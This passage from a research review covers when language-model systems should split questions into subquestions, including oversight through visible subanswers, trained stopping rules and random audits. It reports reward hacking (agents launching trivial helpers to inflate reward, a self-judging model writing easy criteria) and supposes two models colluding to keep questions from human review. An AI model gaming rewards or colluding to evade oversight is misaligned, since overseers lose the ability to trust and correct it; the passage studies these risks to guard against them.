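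The finished program runs without the strong models. Mazza and Levi report that it matches frontier reasoning models at a fraction of their running cost, and that its advantage over other methods grows as the leaf model gets weaker. But a tree that faces a new question each time can't spread out the cost of finding good splits, as a company can when it applies the same policy to thousands of conversations.

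### Whether to put the stronger model above or below

Most recent comparisons favour putting the stronger model at the top. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model supervised two 3-billion models on search tasks. The system did almost as well as one that used 7-billion models throughout, at 42% lower cost and with 32% less delay. *AOrchestra* (2026) tried the reverse, with a weak 8-billion model delegating to the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. This system scored 57%, compared with 80% when Gemini did both jobs and 49% when Gemini worked alone. The weak manager still helped, but the system missed most of the possible gain. Training the 8-billion model to delegate raised the score to 68%.

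*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) varied the size of the top model and the size of its helpers separately on GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks. When an 8-billion-parameter top model reasoned before acting, the system scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 with helpers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, respectively. Without that reasoning, the size of the helpers mattered more. All of these scores are low, so the test may have been too hard to measure the benefit of better helpers.

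*OptAgent* (2026), on running buildings, tested 25 pairings of model sizes and also found that the top model mattered most. However, its accuracy measure includes planning and choosing which agent to use, which the top model does itself. In *SwarmBench* (2026), an AI judge rated models on splitting a task, delegating the parts and combining the results. The models got their lowest ratings for combining, and weaker models did especially badly at it.

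Kim and colleagues found the opposite on a web research test. In their centralised systems, strong helpers under a weak manager did better than the reverse for all three model families. With Anthropic's models, this arrangement scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 when the strong model filled every role.

These results are consistent if what matters is which nodes are left with the hard work. A search through conflicting web pages is still hard after a manager delegates it, but extracting one figure from one page is easy. If leaves and combining steps were equally error-prone, it would make sense to use the better model for the leaves, since the tree above has about twice as many of them. Raising the accuracy of the 27 leaves from 95% to 99% triples the chance that the final answer is right, while doing the same for the 13 nodes that split raises it by 71%. A strong model at the top is worth using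 when it makes the leaf questions so easy that a small model rarely gets them wrong. All of these systems delegate to only a few helpers, so they provide little evidence about trees in which dozens of leaves must all be right.

### When a leaf doesn't know

Cheap models are much more attractive as leaves if they can decline to answer. Suppose the leaves that are right 95% of the time return "I don't know" in place of four out of five wrong answers and one in twenty right answers. On average, 2.4 of the 27 leaves abstain. If their parents pass those questions to the strong model, and it gets 99% of them right, the root is right 74% of the time. This is almost as good as using the strong model for every leaf, and it costs about as much as 5 strong calls instead of 27. The strong model may do worse than 99%, since these questions were hard for the cheap model.

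The parent can also discard an abstention. In Minions, an abstention usually means that a chunk of text doesn't contain the requested fact, so the system drops it and GPT-4o doesn't have to read it. This is safe as long as another chunk has the answer. But if the small model abstains because it didn't understand the right page, the fact is lost and nothing records the loss. A leaf should therefore report whether the fact is missing from its chunk or whether it couldn't tell.

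A parent that needs every subanswer may have to abstain when any of its children does. If every parent works this way and each of 27 leaves abstains 4% of the time, the root gives no answer 67% of the time. An abstention is better than a wrong answer only if somebody can act on it. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) has each leaf mark its result as resolved or unresolved, and a leaf that runs out of time returns what it found and lists the remaining gaps, so the level above can ask about only those.

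It is sometimes better for a node to guess. In the shortest-path task, the rule for finding the first point on a path returns a random neighbour if none of its candidates is adjacent. The guess is sometimes right, and the model can learn from later rounds that compare it with other candidates.

### Why smaller leaves are easier to oversee

A direct answer to a large question gives an overseer little to check. If one call judges a whole transit design to be sound, the model's reasons stay hidden. The model can write out its reasoning, but the written steps may not be what produced its answer. Splitting the question into construction costs, likely delays and service for different neighbourhoods lets the overseer find the subanswer that looks wrong. It also makes such a mismatch between reasoning and answer less likely, because the model answering each leaf sees only that leaf's question and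 has less chance to slant its answer towards a conclusion the larger question suggests.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a 2023 Anthropic paper by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, compared an ordinary chain of thought with two ways of splitting a question. The tests used a model from the Claude 1.3 generation and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In the first way of splitting, the model wrote and answered its subquestions in one text. In the second, it answered each subquestion in a separate call that didn't include the original question.

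| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after researchers put a mistake into the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

When a mistake in the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. By this test, separate calls produced the most faithful reasoning. They also gave the best protection against a user's wrong suggestion, because the leaves never saw it. Another kind of bias, examples in which the right answer was always "A", had little effect on any of the three methods. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that all of these measures are indirect, because nobody can observe the model's true reasoning.

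The second row of the table also describes a weakness, because an answer that depends on its subanswers goes wrong more often when one of them is wrong. Because of this dependence, leaves are worth inspecting and their accuracy matters more. With separate calls, the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, and when it got no answer, it sometimes asked again without fixing them.

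In the 2023 method, the final call could still ignore the subanswers. SCOPE prevents this by having code combine them. Every verdict comes with a record of each leaf question, the text the leaf read and the label it returned. When a verdict is wrong, an AI analyst uses these records to repair the system, rerunning the code with different labels to find which leaf answers would have had to change. SCOPE's verdicts also stay nearly the same from run to run, while reasoning models reverse a substantial share of theirs. But each leaf returns only a label, so an overseer can see which leaf answer was wrong but not why.

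IDA makes this kind of oversight harder. Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the splits, and that the procedure the model learns will generally not resemble them. They consider this an advantage because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But each time the base case moves up a level, there is another layer of subanswers that overseers can't see.

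Overseers can restore a layer of the tree by splitting a sample of the questions that the distilled model now answers directly. If 1% of the model's answers are wrong and overseers check one in twenty, they will catch sight of an average of one wrong answer for every 2,000 the model gives. They could also add a value for visible reasoning to the stopping rule. If visible reasoning is worth 5% of a right answer and each call costs 1%, a split into three is worthwhile even when it is up to one point less accurate than a direct answer. In the 2023 test, separate calls were 4.2 points less accurate than a chain of thought, so to justify splitting, the more faithful reasoning would have had to be worth at least 4.2% of a right answer plus the cost of the extra calls.

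## Can a system learn when to stop?

A designer can set a threshold or a depth limit by hand, but a system can also learn when to stop. One method is to answer every training question both directly and by splitting, then train a predictor of whether splitting improves the answer enough to justify the extra calls. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model chooses whether to answer or split, receives a reward for right answers minus a penalty for each call, and gradually learns to repeat the choices that earned higher rewards.

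### Learning from both answers

Evans and colleagues suggested the predictor for IDA in 2019. A system that always runs both the fast distilled model and the slow amplified process during training can learn from every question what the slow process adds. They took the idea from a 2016 paper by Alex Graves on recurrent neural networks, which process an input in repeated steps. Graves gave the network an extra output, the probability of halting at the current step. Because the network runs long computations during training, ordinary training can adjust this probability along with the rest of the network. Evans and colleagues' review reports mixed results from later work. One group improved a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, by adding Graves's mechanism, while another found that a network with a fixed number of steps did about as well.

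The predictor should estimate how much a question would gain from splitting, which a node's confidence doesn't measure. Two kinds of question can be equally hard to answer directly but gain very different amounts from splitting, as the earlier comparison of web browsing with financial analysis suggests.

Park, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Stop-RAG*, trained a predictor to decide when a system that searches for documents in rounds should stop and answer. During training, the system always ran all ten searches. After each search it wrote eight answers, and their average score against the correct answer became the value of stopping there. The value of continuing was at first the best score at any later point. If the scores after four searches are 0.4, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, the predictor learns to continue after the first search, even though the second lowers the score, and to stop after the third. Using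 the best later score overestimates the value of continuing, because a real system can't pick its stopping point in hindsight. As training went on, the method relied more on the predictor's own estimates of later values.

The documents and answers came from a fixed pipeline built on Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

| Stopping rule | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
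|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten searches | 34.5 | 51.0 | 64.9 |
| The model decides when prompted | 34.2 | 51.4 | 64.9 |
| Trained predictor | 36.8 | 52.4 | 68.2 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, the trained predictor averaged 5.1 searches and the prompted model 5.0, so the gain came from stopping at better moments. On MuSiQue, the predictor averaged 8.6 searches and the prompted model 7.6, and the extra searches found more of the relevant documents.

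Park and colleagues also trained a classifier that learned whether stopping or continuing was better, but not by how much. It scored 33.3 on MuSiQue, worse than always searching ten times. This is probably because it treats a near tie and a large difference as equally important.

The method does not penalize searches, so the predictor stops only when further documents would make the answer worse. A penalty would be simple to add. In the example with four searches, a penalty of 0.25 per search lowers the best later value, as seen from the first stopping point, from 0.8 to 0.3. The predictor would then learn to stop at that first point, where the value is 0.4.

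A predictor can also be used partway through a direct answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues estimate the chance that an unfinished answer will turn out right, using a small network that reads the language model's internal state. In one example, a model asked for half of 24 has written "To halve 24: 24", and the estimate is 0.83. The estimate rises to 0.95 if the model then writes a division sign and falls to 0.27 if it writes a multiplication sign. The system abstains when the estimate drops below a set value. This saved up to 95% of tokens when the system abstained often, and the small network also worked on a set of problems it hadn't trained on. An amplification node could split the question at that point instead of abstaining. If splitting were worth 0.77, the node would abandon its direct answer after the multiplication sign but not before.

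### Charging for calls

In reinforcement learning, the reward for answering a question can be

R = r − k·n

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of calls, and k is the charge per call, measured as before. Suppose a direct answer takes one call and a split into three takes five. Direct answers are right 90% of the time on easy questions, 70% on medium ones and 30% on hard ones. Splitting raises these figures to 94%, 86% and 70%. At k = 0.02, a direct answer to a hard question earns an average of 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 and a split earns 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, so the model should learn to split it. An easy question earns 0.88 directly and 0.84 by splitting.

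If the three kinds are equally common, the charge has this effect on a model that learns perfectly:

| Charge per call | What the model splits | Right answers | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Everything | 83% | 5.0 |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | Medium and hard questions | 82% | 3.7 |
| 0.04 to 0.10 | Hard questions | 77% | 2.3 |
| Above 0.10 | Nothing | 63% | 1.0 |

In real training, the model may not learn to split hard questions, because it is usually bad at splitting when it starts. If its first attempts succeed only 25% of the time, they earn 0.15, while direct answers earn 0.28. The model then splits less and less, and never gets the practice that would have raised its success rate to 70%.

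*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team, calls this failure "serial collapse". It describes a model trained as an orchestrator, which can launch subagents that work in parallel. The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (launching subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first part encourages the model to try delegating. On its own, it would also encourage what the report calls spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator launches many subagents without dividing the task sensibly. The second part is meant to prevent that. λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so eventually only the final result counts.

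The team limits "critical steps", which count only the slowest subagent in each parallel group, instead of penalizing calls. If the orchestrator takes one step and then launches subagents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the total is 21 steps but only 11 are critical. Adding twenty more ten-step subagents to the same group would leave the critical count at 11. This suits a company that wants fast answers, but it does little to limit total computation. On broad web searches, the system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. Kimi says in its announcement that the model can direct up to 100 subagents.

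### What models learn when calls are free

Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, trained a small model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The model can write a "spawn" command, which starts several copies on different parts of the search, and each copy ends with a "join" command that returns its result. The copies can't read each other's work before they join, as the later *ThreadWeaver* (2025) explains. The model first imitated 500,000 searches written by an ordinary program, then practised with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions.

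With a limit of about 4,000 tokens per copy, the multi-copy system solved 83.4% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for a model that searched in a single text. Part of that advantage came from using more text overall. When each system had 20,000 tokens in total, the scores were 80.1% and 66.6%. Reinforcement learning made the searches both longer and wider, as one would expect when using extra copies carries no penalty.

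Gandhi and colleagues, whose recursive crafting agents appeared earlier, also set no price on calls, only limits on depth and on the steps each agent may take. Each node's reward is

R = s + λ × (average success of its immediate children)

where s is the node's own success. With λ = 0.4, a node that succeeds and has three successful children out of four earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. When Gandhi and colleagues instead paid for the number of successful children, the agents launched more and more helpers on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and success on the main task collapsed after about 40 training steps. Under that rule, a node with ten trivial but successful children earns 4 for them even if it fails its own task.

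Rewarding the average stopped the runaway growth, but it still favours splitting. A direct answer that is right 90% of the time gets an average reward of 0.9, while a split that is right only 55% of the time gets 0.95 if every child succeeds. This is a reason to remove the bonus once the model has learned to delegate, or to leave it out entirely. Gandhi and colleagues used it only for long transcripts and set λ to zero on their other two tasks, where the untrained model already delegated enough to learn from.

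Gandhi and colleagues' web research results suggest that an agent may take many more steps when training does not penalize calls. The recursive agent answered 40% of 50 test questions and the single agent 24%. On the questions that both answered, the recursive agent took 121 steps on average and the single agent 5. If other questions took as many extra steps, the gain of 16 points would be worthwhile only if a right answer were worth more than about 725 steps. A penalty for each call during training might have taught the agent not to split the easier questions. Gandhi and colleagues call for tests that measure how efficiently agents use computation as well as how often they succeed.

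### Judging subquestions that have no known answer

A node can learn from its own success only if there is a way to check whether it succeeded. In the crafting game, a program checks every subtask. When Gandhi and colleagues gave each node the root's result instead of its own, success fell from 89% to 79%. For web research and transcripts, they had another language model judge the subtasks, which takes many calls and can go wrong.

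In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) train the agent to do most of the judging. Before a node delegates a subtask, it writes a weighted list of success criteria, which it can't change afterwards. When the child finishes, another call to the same model scores the work against the list, and that score becomes the child's reward.

Because the same set of weights both solves and judges, rewarding the model for criteria that lead to high scores could teach it to write easy criteria. Scores would then rise without the work improving. Lyu and colleagues therefore run several attempts at the same subtask and use a program or an outside judge to sort them into successes and failures. They reward the model for criteria that rank the successes above the failures.

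Simply allowing a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to delegate added only 3 to 4 points to its success rate. After training, the full method reached 74.3% on crafting and 65.1% on a set of text games that require coordination, compared with 68.9% and 51.9% for Gandhi and colleagues' method. On the text games, calls to the outside judge during training fell from about 148,000 to 36,000.

Outside checks mattered a great deal. When Lyu and colleagues also rewarded criteria for spreading the scores widely, whether or not the high scores went to successful attempts, success on crafting fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. They acknowledge that they tested only one small model on two artificial benchmarks, and that the method may be less robust when checks are rare or unreliable.

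### Splitting where an adversary expects a mistake

An adversarial version of IDA uses a second model, the adversary, to decide which questions to amplify further. A human receives a question and either answers it or writes two subquestions. The distilled model drafts an answer to each subquestion, and the adversary predicts how bad each draft is. The system keeps the better draft and sends the other subquestion to a human, who may split it again. In a tree with four levels of two-way splits, humans then split 4 questions instead of 15.

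Splitting exactly one of the two subquestions wastes effort when both drafts are good and is risky when both are bad. One suggested refinement is to split each subquestion independently, with a chance that rises with its draft's predicted error. If both drafts look good, the system usually keeps both, and the step amounts to ordinary distillation. The chance of splitting probably has to start high and fall during training, because the distilled model's first drafts will be poor.

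The adversary could also help people review finished answers. In a balanced tree with about 1,000 nodes, a perfect adversary could lead a reviewer to an error in about ten choices. But some errors may be too hard for any adversary to find. And if both models had goals of their own, they could cooperate to keep a particular question from reaching a human. The proposal includes no experiments, so it is unknown how well an adversary would predict errors in practice.

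### Why the rule goes out of date in IDA

A rule trained in an early round of IDA will keep splitting questions that the model has since learned to answer directly. Suppose splitting a certain kind of question gives a right answer 90% of the time and takes four more calls than answering directly, and each extra call is worth 2% of a right answer. The node should then answer directly once its direct accuracy passes 82%. If direct accuracy rises from 60% to 85% in one round of training, the old rule will still split the question, which adds 5 points of accuracy but uses calls worth 8 points.

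The opposite mistake, answering directly when the system should split, is more serious. It can happen when training on new questions damages an old ability. If direct accuracy fell from 85% to 50% and the system kept answering directly, it would lose 32 points per question after allowing for the calls saved. The loss might go unnoticed, because a system that always answers a question directly produces no split answers to compare.

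The rule that Kieback and colleagues proposed needs only a small calibration for each new model, but they didn't test it against a trained rule. A designer who wants a trained rule can keep the distilled model fixed during each round, then refit the rule on fresh questions at the end of the round. If each split produces three subquestions, answering 1,000 questions both directly and by splitting takes 6,000 calls. The Kimi Team likewise kept its subagents fixed while training the orchestrator, partly because training both together was unstable.

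A learned rule also has to work on subquestions, which may be very different from the questions people ask. The distilled model is least reliable on unfamiliar questions, and a predictor trained on the same data probably will be too. Gandhi and colleagues address this by training on subtasks the model generates, and they weight every depth equally so that the levels with the most subtasks don't dominate.

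Hiding the rest of the tree from a node also helps. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* compares two kinds of model trained on the same worked solutions. One is given the whole solution so far. The other opens a new context for each subproblem with a "call" marker and closes it with a "return" marker, so it also learns where to open and close subproblems. With enough data, the full-context model caught up on problems like those in training, but it failed on solutions only modestly longer, while the recursive model stayed accurate.

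The paper attributes the failure to misleading clues. If the answer to an inner step happens to equal the final answer throughout training, a model that can see it may learn to copy it. A separate context removes such clues, but it can't help with a subquestion whose own wording or content is new. The recursive model also learned from solutions that already split the problem correctly, so the result doesn't show that a model can discover good stopping points on its own.

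### Checking direct answers at random

The previous section suggested splitting a sample of directly answered questions so that overseers can inspect the reasoning. These audits can also show whether the stopping rule is out of date. If the system audits 5% of 1,000 direct answers, with splits into three, the audits take 250 calls and raise the total number of calls by a quarter. The sample has to be random because one chosen by the model's confidence would miss the mistakes the model is confident about. Random selection also limits the danger of two models steering a question away from humans, provided neither can influence which answers are audited.

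Small audits give rough results. If 8 of 50 audited answers differ from the answers produced by splitting, the true rate of disagreement is probably between about 6% and 26%. If 400 audits find the same 16% rate, the range narrows to between 12% and 20%. A designer can pool results from several days, but not from several rounds of distillation, because each round changes the model.

Disagreement between a direct answer and a split answer doesn't show which is wrong. Suppose direct answers are right 95% of the time and split answers 90%, with independent errors that never produce the same wrong answer. The two then disagree on 14.5% of questions, and the direct answer is right in about two thirds of those cases. A system that treated every split answer as correct would learn to split more, even though splitting made it less accurate. A person or an outside check therefore has to settle at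 least some of the disagreements.

Audits also miss mistakes that both methods make, such as a false belief that the distilled model learned from earlier split answers. People therefore also have to check a few of the cases where the methods agree, preferably in a way that doesn't use the model.

The system can run the opposite test by also directly answering a random sample of the questions it normally splits. This test needs fewer calls, only one extra per question, because the system already has the answer from splitting. If the two answers begin to agree almost every time on some kind of question, the distilled model may have learned to answer it in one call. After checking some of those answers by other means, the designer can let the node answer such questions directly.
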